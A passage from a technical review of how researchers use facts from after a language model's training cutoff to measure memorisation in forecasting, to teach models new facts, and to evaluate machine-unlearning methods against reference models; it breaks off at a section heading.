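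Llama's judgments of headlines predicted returns more strongly in 2024 than before, at 0.44 points per step compared with an earlier average of 0.21. A simple comparison by date would therefore have shown no benefit from memory, but Gao and colleagues found one by comparing days within the period before the cutoff.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) changed only the date in a forecasting question. In one prompt, they told Kimi K2 to ignore everything after May 2002, gave it economic figures for spring 2005 and asked for the US central bank's interest rate in May 2006. The model reasoned from the rate rises of the 1990s and answered 5 percent, the actual rate. To find out whether the date had helped, they repeated such prompts with the same figures but a forecast date far in the future. If the model relies only on the figures, its forecasts should follow the same distribution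 for both dates.

None of the models they tested passed. Failing is a clear warning, but it does not prove that a model had memorized the outcome, because a careful forecaster who had heard no news for decades might trust old patterns less than one who had missed three years. Eliseev and Seleznev point to another bias that would remain even if the model had no memory of the outcomes. For past dates, a model's training data covers a great deal about policy and public debate that the prompt leaves out. The model lacks this background for dates after its release, so its accuracy on past dates will overstate its accuracy on future ones.

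Other economists have tried to measure the contribution of memory separately. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 after the older model's cutoff, and builds a benchmark currency portfolio entirely from the model's memory of past returns. With models trained to yearly cutoffs, as in *DatedGPT* (2026), researchers can run earlier and later versions on the same headlines. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids the problem by asking models to estimate economic indicators before their official release, when the models cannot have memorized them.

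### When scores do not drop

Some studies find no abrupt change in scores at the cutoff. This shows that memory had little effect only if the model could have learned the outcomes from its training data and would have scored higher by recalling them. There must also be enough questions to detect that benefit, and the questions about events after the cutoff must not be easier than those about earlier events.

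Siu, Liang and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions in *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026). They asked six open models which drug targets (the molecules, usually proteins, that drugs act on) would enter their first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year from 2021 to 2026. They compared each of the 6,394 correct targets with ten incorrect ones that companies had already tried for related diseases. The AUC for ranking correct targets above incorrect ones changed by −0.007 after the models' cutoffs (95 percent interval −0.035 to +0.021).

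The models' AUCs were between about 0.72 and 0.77, so even the largest drop inside the interval would be about a seventh of their advantage over guessing. Counting how often companies had tried each target for related diseases did about as well, with an AUC of 0.754. The researchers also used this count to check whether the later questions were easier. The models' scores rose by 0.016 relative to the count's after the cutoff, with an interval from −0.024 to +0.056.

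Trials that companies announced before the cutoff but started after it could have hidden a drop in the score. Siu and colleagues still found no drop when they left out the first year after each cutoff. They also showed that the score rises when a model has the answer. The newest version of their medical database usually contained the trial in question, much like the search results that leak later news. With that version, Llama 3.1 70B's AUC after the cutoff rose from 0.74 to 0.91.

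Recalling an answer from training is much harder than reading it in the prompt, so the models may have trained on the trial records without retaining them. This makes no difference to judging the scores. But the result doesn't carry over to elections, which get far more coverage than a first trial of an obscure protein, or to larger models, which may remember more.

The null result in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* is much less informative. Its interval includes an advantage of up to 8.5 points for the potentially exposed period, and the scoring would also make any effect of memory hard to detect. Given a field's recent papers, a model proposes five research ideas, and another model judges whether any paper from roughly the next three months matches one of them. GPT-4.1 had a match in about 73 percent of cases in the later period. Across the models tested,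 the vaguest ideas matched about 41 percent of the time and the most specific ones about 21 percent. A model can therefore do well with broad suggestions, and remembering the details of a particular paper may add little to its score.

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho et al., 2026) tested 13 models on US household surveys, with questions such as how much a family would spend or whether an unemployed person would find work. It found no large, systematic drop in performance on data released after 16 February 2026, and suggests this is because training data seldom includes individual households' answers. That explanation is plausible, and would make these questions a poor test of memorisation. However, Claude Fable 5.1, which did best, and GPT-6 Astra have cutoffs after that date, so they may have trained on some of the later data.

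Small samples are a particular problem in economics. Suppose memory raises a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 50 to 60 percent. A researcher would need about 385 independent questions on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A government figure published once a quarter would take about 96 years to provide enough questions for one side.

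## Teaching a model facts from after its cutoff

All of these comparisons use a model as its developer left it. A researcher who can change the model's parameters can instead train it on what it missed, which researchers call knowledge injection. The researcher first confirms that the model doesn't know a post-cutoff fact by asking about it, then trains the model on text that states the fact, asks again, and checks whether the model has lost anything it knew before. This shows how the same model answers the same question with and without the training, and the difference between those two outcomes defines memorisation.

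The change in a model's accuracy after the extra training also includes any effects of that training besides learning the facts. For example, practising short questions about the news may help a model answer more of them correctly without teaching it any news. To allow for this, the researcher can choose at random which post-cutoff facts to teach and use difference-in-differences, subtracting the improvement on untaught facts from the improvement on taught ones.

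A model that can repeat a training sentence may be unable to use the fact in any other way, so the questions need to vary. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) tests each of its invented facts in five ways. One of these facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C.

| Type of question | Example |
|---|---|
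| Recall | How does Zorvathine change between solid and liquid? |
| Rephrasing | What happens to it below −10 °C? |
| Application | How would you turn a solid piece into liquid? |
| Combination with other knowledge | Could a Zorvathine container hold liquid nitrogen? |
| Contrast | How does its response to cooling differ from an ordinary metal's? |

### The score before training

A fact from after a model's cutoff may still have leaked into its training data, or the model may be able to guess it. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the original model gave acceptable answers to 4 percent of the questions even though the facts were invented. Researchers therefore have to test the model on the same questions before and after teaching it the facts.

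*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) selects 1,415 real facts about manufacturers that OLMo 2 1B did not know before the training. It drops any fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, because the model could copy the answer from the question. It also allows at most 60 facts per manufacturer, to limit what a model can gain by always naming the same company.

A low starting score can also mislead if the wording or format of the questions keeps the model from giving answers it has learned. Asking the same kind of questions about older facts helps check for this. *Composition Collapse* (2026) made such a comparison and found that its models did far worse on events from November 2024 onwards than on older facts, so the questions could detect knowledge where the models had it.

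The starting score also affects how much a model appears to learn. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught models new material by adjusting their parameters within the rounding error of a compressed copy. When they taught a model eight Python libraries in turn, its score rose by 10.7 points wherever it had started below 28 percent, but by only 2.7 points on a library where it had started at 31.1 percent. Only that library started above 28 percent, so the smaller gain might have another cause. The training loss fell normally for that library too, so a falling loss does not prove that a model has learned anything new. Liu and colleagues also report that, in a separate test, models learned 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts. They confirmed beforehand that the facts were absent from six of the models but did not check the three largest, which were perhaps the most likely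 to contain some of them already.

### From definitions to invented passages

In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) provided a basis for these experiments but did not train a model themselves. They collected about 2,100 entities that first appeared between 2017 and 2021, hid phrases in sentences from their Wikipedia articles, and measured models' perplexity on the hidden words. For example, they hid "DNA inside the cell" in a sentence about what mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram.

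They then put a definition of the entity, the first sentence of its article, in front of the question. For Google's T5, this cut perplexity from 19.4 to 13.6 on entities from 2020 and 2021, which the model had not seen in training, and from 15.4 to 11.7 on entities from 2017 to 2019. The definition helped more with the unseen entities, as expected if the model lacked information about them. But a random entity's definition also lowered T5's perplexity on the unseen group, to 17.3, so some of the benefit did not come from information about the entity. The dataset also dates some entities too late, such as RNA vaccines, which it places in 2020.

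Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, trained models on new information instead of supplying it in the prompt. They had GPT-4 write passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars, using the definitions in Onoe and colleagues' dataset as templates. They then resumed pretraining OLMo models from saved checkpoints, replacing a small part of some batches with these passages. A passage appeared either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps, with the repetitions either identical or paraphrased.

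After each exposure, the model assigned a higher probability to the fact, and the probability then fell again as training continued on other text. The rise was largest for the exact training sentence, smaller for a paraphrase of it, and smallest for a statement that combined several sentences of the passage. To measure the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated

share retained after t steps = (ℓₜ − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

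where ℓ is the log-probability of the tested phrase. If it starts at −10, peaks at −6 and later falls to −9, the model has kept a quarter of the gain.

Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but their gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two were about equal. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on the exact ones. A 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than a 1-billion-parameter model, but a checkpoint already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on 170 billion. This last result may apply only to invented facts, since even extensive training gives a model little knowledge related to the politics of Mars.

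### What rewritten copies add

Anyone updating a finished model usually has only one or a few documents about each new event. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida et al., 2025) studied this situation using 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and Llama 2 7B, whose stated cutoff is September 2022. GPT-4o wrote four questions about each article, 468 in all. The lower limit was the model's score without further training, and the upper limit was that same model's score with the right article in the prompt.

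Training on the articles alone improved scores only modestly. The researchers then added between 1 and 40 rewritten versions of each article, and scores generally rose with the number of versions. Rewriting in four styles (simple, encyclopaedic, dense, and question-and-answer) worked better than repeatedly asking for a paraphrase. The best result was within a few points of the upper limit, about level with a system that searched for the article and put it in the prompt.

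Some of this success may come from practice on similar questions. GPT-4o wrote both the training and test questions, and without the question-and-answer versions, the score fell to about the level of simple paraphrasing. The score fell less when Llama 2 did its own rewriting, and training on Llama 2's rewrites without the questions and answers gave better results than training on GPT-4o's. Llama 2's rewrites are also better evidence that variety itself helps, because GPT-4o might have added facts from its own training, while Llama 2 had only the article to work from.

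*PASTA* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) extended the approach, teaching Llama 3.1 8B the contents of 128 Japanese entertainment articles from May to July 2024. The model has a cutoff of December 2023 and initially answered 2 percent of the questions about the articles correctly. Each round of training had three stages. The model trained first on 200 paraphrases of each article, then on 50 questions with answers, and finally on pairs of the correct answer and its own answer, to make the correct one more likely.

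One article reported that the singer Fujii Kaze held the top three places on a chart in Thailand, while the duo Creepy Nuts had topped charts in six other countries. After the first stage, the model credited Fujii Kaze with topping the charts in those six countries. After the second, it named his three songs correctly but added that one had been number one for six weeks, which was not in the article. It gave the correct answer with no additions only after the third stage.

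At the end of each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 newly written questions.

| Training | Rounds | Best score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 7 | 0.26 |
| All three stages, 5 question pairs per article | 8 | 0.49 |
| All three stages, 20 paraphrases per article | 8 | 0.63 |
| All three stages, as first designed | 7 | 0.68 |
| All three stages, 500 question pairs per article | 2 | 0.82 |

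A score of 0.82 on 100 questions is uncertain by about 8 points either way, which is small compared with the rise from 0.02. The articles were at most about 500 characters long, and the same model wrote both the training and test questions from them. With 500 training questions per article, few test questions can have asked about anything the trained model had not already practised. The result is strong evidence that the trained model could recall the articles when asked in new words, but little evidence of whether it could draw conclusions from them.

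### Reciting a fact and using it

O'Neill and colleagues tested this difference in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on each fact either as a single statement in two formats or as 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions, consequences and contrasts. Under strict grading, an answer had to give the conclusion the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted a statement of the relevant fact. For example, a model that answers the liquid nitrogen question by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C passes only the lenient test.

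Lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones after training on the repeated statement, but only 3 to 4 points higher after training on varied examples. Most of this reduction came from varied wording rather than from the worked consequences in the varied examples, since 24 prompts limited to recall and rephrasing also cut the gap, from 27.4 points to 5.4. Repeating the statement for longer did not consistently help the model use the fact. Part of the gap may be a habit, since a model trained many times on one sentence may produce it whatever the question is.

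Training on varied examples also did less damage to facts the model had already learned. O'Neill and colleagues taught the 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts in a row. It then correctly answered 46 percent of questions about the first nineteen if all the training used varied examples, and 1 percent if it used repeated statements. In another experiment, they chose the training method for an original fact separately from the method for ten later facts. Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points, while the method used for the original fact made no clear difference.

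After repeated-statement training, a model that failed every question about an earlier fact still typically kept 69 percent of the original increase in the log-probability of the sentence stating that fact. Wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that no trace of a fact remains, which matters for judging whether unlearning has worked.

Models have trouble combining old facts as well as new ones. The models in *Composition Collapse* failed to combine older facts even though they could reliably state each one. It is therefore fairer to judge a model's inferences from new facts against the same kind of inference from facts it learned in pretraining than against a perfect score. Liu and colleagues' method did well by that standard, because their model linked two newly taught facts about twice as often as it linked two facts of the same form from pretraining.

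*The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models start to recall facts and start to recognise them at different points in training. It also reviews evidence that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer the reverse question. A study that uses only multiple-choice questions, or asks about each fact in only one direction, can give the wrong idea of what the model has learned.

### Training on newer web pages

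A developer updating a model is more likely to use billions of tokens of recent web text than a few rewritten articles. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, did this with six models. They trained five models with a December 2023 cutoff on pages crawled from March 2024 to June 2025. The sixth, Gemma 3 1B, had an August 2024 cutoff, so its pages started later. The main training set had 6 billion tokens of educational text. They left Qwen models out of the main comparison because Qwen's developer publishes no cutoff, and a wrong guess would have put old events among the new ones and old pages in the training text.

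The models answered true/false and multiple-choice questions from daily news. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike accuracy, gives little credit for always choosing the most common answer. The last column covers pages published after the training text ended.

| Change in score | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff | Pages newer than all training text |
|---|---|---|---|
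| OLMo 2 7B | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.059 |
| Gemma 3 1B | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.028 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.017 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.049 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.007 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.023 |
| Average | +0.027 | +0.043 | +0.028 |

Five of the six models improved on events from before their cutoffs, although the gain for Llama 3.1 8B rounds to zero. Öncel and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to repetition. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in each crawl were new, so training also repeated older material.

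The last column gives reason to doubt that the models learned many specific events. Scores rose by 0.028 even on questions about events after the crawls ended, which no training page could have reported. If scores would rise that much without the models learning the events, reading about them accounts for only 0.015 of the 0.043 improvement. Scores also moved by up to 0.015 when the researchers retrained two of the models. The subtraction is rough because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

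Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained Llama 3.2 3B in three rounds, each on six months of pages. Its score on events from the first half of 2025 rose from 0.507 to 0.566 after training only on pages from the first half of 2024, and to 0.589 after all three rounds. Most of the gain came before the model could have read about the events. More recent background knowledge may have helped it guess, or further training may have made it better at answering this type of question.

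The results suggest that the models both learned something about the newer period and got better at answering questions in general. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose by an average of 4.1 points for events after the cutoff and 0.5 points for earlier ones, which is consistent with learning about the newer period. On true/false questions, it rose by 4.6 and 5.4 points, which looks more like a general improvement. These averages come from the researchers' count of changed answers. The accuracies they list elsewhere show the same pattern, but weaker, with smaller changes for some models.

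An average score can also hide forgetting. OLMo 2 7B went from wrong to right on 26.0 percent of the true/false questions about earlier events and from right to wrong on 9.3 percent. Some of these changes may be guesses that happened to flip.

A model is most likely to lose facts close to the new ones it is taught. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued training Gemma 2 9B on facts that change over time, such as who coached a football club in a given year, and included the older answers for some of them. For facts whose older answers were left out, the model lost about 25 percent of the past-year answers it had originally got right, while its answers about unrelated facts did not get worse. The usual tests of retention would miss this loss. Abonizio and colleagues used seven general tests of reading and common sense, and Yamamoto and Kawahara used a Japanese conversation test, but neither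 study asked about older news. The model's rating on the conversation test fell from 4.42 to 3.81 over seven rounds.

### Facts from each decade since 1930

If a model's cutoff is old enough, a researcher can draw on almost a century of new facts. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) used Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia summaries, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s, half about people and half about events.

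They kept the training method fixed so they could compare how well other language models could prepare the training data. One copy of Talkie, the teacher, receives a passage, a question and an answer. A second copy, the student, receives only the question and the answer so far. At each token, training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, so that the student learns to respond as if it had the passage.

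| Who prepared the training data | Facts from after 1930 | Facts from before 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (untrained Talkie) | 39.1% | 47.8% |
| People, using keywords and rules | 48.4% | 48.6% |
| Kimi-3, average of three runs | 60.6% | 48.7% |

The untrained score shows why the starting point needs measuring. If each question has four options, guessing would give 25 percent, so Talkie was scoring above chance by using clues in the questions or what it had learned about the earlier world. It did only 9 points better on facts from before 1931, some of which could have been in its training data.

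Training on Kimi-3's data added 21.5 points, the largest gain among the seven models tested. The content of the training data mattered a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three attempts used the same sources and training method but reached 57.3, 43.9 and 44.0 percent. Kimi-3's best score rose from 58.9 to 61.5 percent when it replaced up to ten different questions per source with five questions and their paraphrases. This fits the other evidence that rewording helps, but it is a single comparison.

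The models received their score on the 1,000 questions after each of up to 20 rounds and kept the best result, so some of the gain may come from tuning the data to those particular questions. The hidden test could not detect this because it covered only older facts. Yuan and colleagues also give one score for all ten decades, so we can't tell whether Talkie learned about the 1930s more easily than about the 2020s, which are much further from anything in its training.

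### Real facts and invented facts

Real post-cutoff facts come with the kind of context found in ordinary training data. An article about a new song mentions a singer, a chart and a country that the model may have already learned about, so a researcher can test whether the new fact changes the model's answers about them. However, the model may have already learned some of the post-cutoff facts or be able to predict them.

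An invented fact is new to the model because the researcher made it up. The researcher can also pair subjects with answers at random, so that a subject gives no clue to its answer. With real facts, the researcher can still choose at random which ones to teach, but can't change which answer belongs to which subject, such as who won an election. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* gives its invented people employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages from a pool of 66 real entities, so the answers are familiar but their pairings with the people are new.

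But models may learn invented facts differently from real ones. Most of the invented facts used by O'Neill and colleagues contradict what the model learned in pretraining, so training has to override the model's existing predictions as well as add a fact. An invented person, by contrast, has no connection to anything in pretraining that could make facts about them easier to learn. Real events also appear in many independent accounts, whereas invented ones appear only in text written by the researcher or another language model. How fast a model learns invented facts is therefore uncertain evidence of how fast it would learn the news.

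Invented facts don't stay new either. Chang and colleagues published their passages in 2024, so any model with a later cutoff may have trained on them. Using both invented facts and real facts from after the cutoff in one experiment at least shows whether a result depends on the kind of fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* does this with OLMo 2 1B, and measures forgetting with a separate set of facts that the model already knew. It states each new real fact in 15 ways and holds out three of them for testing.

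## Post-cutoff text as the never-trained reference in unlearning

A researcher can teach a model something from after its cutoff and then try to remove it. The result is easier to judge than most attempts at unlearning because the researcher still has the model from before it learned the material. Developers need unlearning for less controlled cases, such as when a person asks them to delete private data or an author objects to the use of a book.

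### The standard an unlearned model has to meet

The material to be removed is called the forget set. Unlearning succeeds if the model ends up behaving like a reference model, one trained on the same data without the forget set. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, write the goal for a single question as

p_unlearned(answer | question) = p_reference(answer | question)

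Many methods aim instead for the lowest possible score on questions about the forget set. But a reference model would not score zero. If someone asks it where a novelist with a Norwegian name was born, it may well guess Oslo. Cong and colleagues prove that pushing such an answer down too far takes the model away from the goal:

distance from the reference model ≥ ρ − α

Here ρ is the probability that the reference model gives to the suppressed answers, α is the highest probability that the unlearning method allows them, and the distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two models give to any set of answers. If the reference model gives Oslo a probability of 30 percent and the method allows at most 1 percent, the distance is at least 29 percentage points. Anyone who notices that the unlearned model names Oslo for other Norwegian writers but never for this one can tell that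 somebody removed something. If the forget set was a patient's medical record, the deletion reveals that the record was in the training data.

A model can also score low on a test of knowledge it still has. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on invented biographies and then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. When given the start of a biography instead of a question, the models still completed it with at least 98 percent accuracy.

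### MUSE

Training a reference model from scratch usually takes too much compute. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of that computation by choosing a forget set from after the model's cutoff. The model had not seen this material, so they could make a reference model by fine-tuning it briefly.

MUSE used BBC news articles from after August 2023 and Llama 2 7B, which came out before then. The articles were divided at random into a forget set of 0.8 million tokens, a retain set of 1.6 million and a holdout set. One copy of Llama 2 was trained on the forget and retain sets for five passes, as the model to be unlearned. Another was trained on the retain set alone, as the reference. The late date makes it unlikely that Llama 2 already knew the articles, and the random split ensures that the three sets differ only by chance. WikiMIA also used text from after the cutoff, but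 it compared new Wikipedia pages with old ones instead of splitting pages at random.

Two of the measures use ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how much of its wording one text shares with another, in the same order. One compares the model's continuation of an article with the real one, and the other compares its answers to questions with the correct answers. The third measure, PrivLeak, tests whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set. It applies Min-K% Prob, the membership score based on a text's least probable tokens, to the forget and holdout articles:

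PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_reference) / AUC_reference

This AUC runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. A value near 0 means the forget articles are more familiar to the model than the holdout articles, as they were before unlearning, while a value near 1 means they are less familiar than articles the model has never seen. Negative PrivLeak therefore indicates too little unlearning and positive PrivLeak too much, and Lee and colleagues accept values between −5 and +5 percent. The reference model's AUC was 0.47. One method had an AUC of about 0.98, so its PrivLeak was (0.98 − 0.47)/0.47, or about +108 percent, close to the maximum of +113 percent.

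The eight methods work in four ways. Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step, making the forget set less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits how far the model moves from its original predictions. The researchers also combined each of these with continued training on the retain set, or with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. The task vector method trains a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits, then subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. "Who's Harry Potter" trains a similar copy but uses it only to adjust the probabilities when the model answers. These are the results for the news articles:

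| | Repeats forget articles | Answers questions on them | PrivLeak | Answers questions on retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | +108.1% | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1% | 44.8 |
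| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | +24.4% | 0.0 |
| NPO, retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | +105.8% | 40.5 |
| NPO, penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8% | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8% | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | +109.6% | 28.3 |

The reference model scored 33.1 on questions about articles it had never seen, so a method that scores zero has overshot. No method came close to the reference model on all four measures. NPO with retain training almost stopped the model from repeating the articles, yet it still answered most of the questions it could answer before. "Who's Harry Potter" nearly matched the reference model on repetition, but its PrivLeak shows that the forget articles had become conspicuously unfamiliar. (The paper's own table labels this result as too little unlearning, which contradicts its formula.)

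Plain gradient ascent produced the PrivLeak score closest to zero, but only because it had ruined the model. A model that can no longer predict any text does equally badly on the forget and holdout articles. PrivLeak is therefore informative only alongside a check that the model still works.

The methods also did more damage when Lee and colleagues enlarged the forget set to 3.3 million tokens or removed four sets one after another. In a second test, the forget set was the Harry Potter books and the retain set was a fan wiki about them. No method brought PrivLeak within the accepted range there either.

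### Checking the measures themselves

Later work has looked more closely at whether such scores can be trusted. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models with a set of facts and 30 without it, then checked which measures could tell the two groups apart. ROUGE ranked a model that had the knowledge above one that lacked it only 79 percent of the time. A model's ROUGE score can rise when it matches parts of an answer unrelated to the fact. The paper also cites earlier evidence that a model can pass PrivLeak and then fail once its parameters are stored at lower precision, a change that adds no information about the forget set.

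Some newer studies measure the distance to the reference model directly. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) combines the MUSE measures into a single distance, with the model before unlearning set at 100 percent. Under this scoring, a method gains nothing by scoring below the reference model on those measures.

Cong and colleagues try to approximate the reference model's predictions without training a reference model. They train two small assistant models, one on the forget set and similar retained material, and the other on that retained material alone. As the main model answers, they subtract the first assistant's predictions from the main model's and add the second's. This gave the best overall score in five of six settings on TOFU, another widely used benchmark. But the main model's parameters don't change, so anyone with access to them still has the original knowledge.

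Even a close match on several measures may not show that a model has unlearned the data. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025) built tests that could distinguish unlearned models from models retrained without the data, for each unlearning method they studied. They used small image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models. Still, it suggests that researchers should train several reference models to measure how much they differ by chance.

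### Invented authors

TOFU, published a few months before MUSE, uses invented facts instead of recent ones. Its dataset has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. The task is to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors from a model fine-tuned on all 200. The reference model is fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

Its main score, forget quality, is based on how probable the model finds the right answer to each question relative to wrong ones. As *K-Bench* (2026) explains, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model. The test looks for the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

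D = max over x of |share of ratios up to x (unlearned) − share of ratios up to x (reference)|

Forget quality is the resulting p-value, so a high score means the test detected no difference between the models. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that four standard approaches, including gradient ascent, consistently score below 0.1.

A high score on a small forget set is weak evidence that unlearning worked. Removing 1 percent of the authors gives only 40 questions to test, and by the usual approximation D must exceed about 0.27 before the p-value drops below 0.1. With 400 questions, a D of about 0.09 is enough. Methods may therefore seem to struggle with larger forget sets partly because the test detects failure better. *K-Bench* adds that TOFU tests only direct questions and answers, so it misses knowledge that a model would reveal in other ways.

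Facts about the invented authors are also more predictable than they seem. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, and it improved on questions about others. They attribute this to patterns that the authors' profiles share, though practice with the question format could also have helped. This is another reason to compare an unlearned model with a reference model instead of random guessing, since the reference model trains on the same retained authors and picks up the same patterns.

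MUSE's articles are about real people and places, so they are a better test than TOFU of whether a method damages related knowledge. In both benchmarks, however, the model learned the forget set during a short round of fine-tuning, while most of what developers want to remove was learned in pretraining.

### Knowledge from fine-tuning and knowledge from pretraining

Fine-tuning changes a finished model slightly, and an unlearning method may be able to reverse that change. Knowledge of a famous person or book may be harder to remove, because the model learned it from thousands of documents while it was learning everything else, so the same parameters may support a great deal of other knowledge. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, raised this objection to TOFU and MUSE and tested unlearning on the two kinds of knowledge separately.

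In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real and invented items more directly, also in models that process images. They paired real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with invented ones, and fine-tuned two models on the invented items. Then they applied NPO with the same settings to the real and invented items. Performance on the invented items collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. The gap was smaller on average across eight methods, because some methods removed almost nothing and others severely damaged the model.

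They also offer a proof that removing pretrained knowledge must cost something. If the score on the target has to fall by γ, the loss of other knowledge is at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where K limits how fast the target score can change as the parameters move, ε₀ limits how fast other knowledge could improve, and μ sets how quickly any movement damages it. The proof assumes that every change to the parameters carries a penalty that grows with the square of its size, which is close to assuming the conclusion. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. For fine-tuned knowledge, they point out that going back to the original model costs nothing. That holds only if everything worth keeping predates the fine-tuning. In MUSE, going back to Llama 2 would delete the retained articles along with the forgotten ones.

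The experiment is better evidence than the proof, but the real and invented items differ in more than the stage of training at which the model learned them. The pictures of the invented landmarks are generated, and the landmarks have no connection to anything else the model has learned. Chew and colleagues also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, for both fine-tuning and unlearning, and this may make fine-tuned knowledge unusually easy to remove. Fine-tuning the models on real landmarks completed after the models' cutoffs would show whether the invented items were unlearned quickly because they were invented or because the models had learned them late.

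For text, the closest evidence is about how often a fact appeared. Krishnan and colleagues repeated some of their invented biographies ten times as often as others. After unlearning, the model answered fewer than 20 percent of questions correctly for both groups, but it still completed the frequent biographies about 20 points more accurately than the rare ones. In OLMo 7B, whose pretraining data is public, unlearning also removed rare facts about capitals faster and more completely than common ones. Widely known concepts are therefore probably harder to remove than MUSE's articles, whatever the stage of training.

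*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) finds that facts are easier to unlearn if the model learned each one from several paraphrases instead of a single description. A benchmark that fine-tunes a model on a single description of each fact could therefore make unlearning look harder than it would be with varied text, which works against the main objection.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, removed much of the uncertainty by putting the forget set into pretraining. They trained pairs of models, one with the added text and one without it, so that the model without it could serve as the reference. They then took book passages and invented biographies that the 8-billion-parameter model had seen 256 times, and tried to remove half of them while keeping the other half. None of the three methods they tested matched the reference model's performance on the text to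 be forgotten without also damaging performance on the text to be kept. The methods therefore fail on pretrained text too, but Wei and colleagues did not test unlearning on the same passages learned through fine-tuning, so the results don't show whether pretrained or fine-tuned text is harder to remove. The model also saw 256 identical copies of each passage, whereas people describe a famous subject in thousands of different ways.

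### Which claims deserve the word

For a famous subject there is usually no reference model, and many studies report success without one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that researchers should reserve the word "unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely listed set of documents, and should test claims of unlearning against a model trained without those documents. They would give other aims different names, such as suppression, editing or refusal. By this standard, TOFU and parts of MUSE test unlearning, while RWKU, which targets famous people, and WMDP, which targets hazardous knowledge, test suppression.

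They think the distinction matters most when training on the forget set taught the model a general skill. Suppose a developer trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission. The model could refuse every question from that dataset and still be better at mathematics for having trained on it. A reference model that never trained on that dataset would lack the improvement, so comparing the two models would reveal it.

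One objection is that retraining a frontier model is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can use a substitute, provided they state what it is, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint from before the forget set entered training. RESTOR, a benchmark that *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses, similarly trains a model on documents containing errors and tests whether unlearning restores the model's earlier knowledge. Another objection is that a reference model may still answer questions about the forget set, because other documents contain the same facts. Yoon and colleagues accept this as correct behaviour, and a company that wants the model to withhold those answers anyway has a different goal.

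Their definition is clear when the request names documents, as a copyright claim usually does. It helps less when a developer wants to remove a subject, because nobody can list every document that contributed to the model's knowledge of it. The developer can call the result suppression, but will still want to know whether the model retains the knowledge.

### A matched control for a widely known concept

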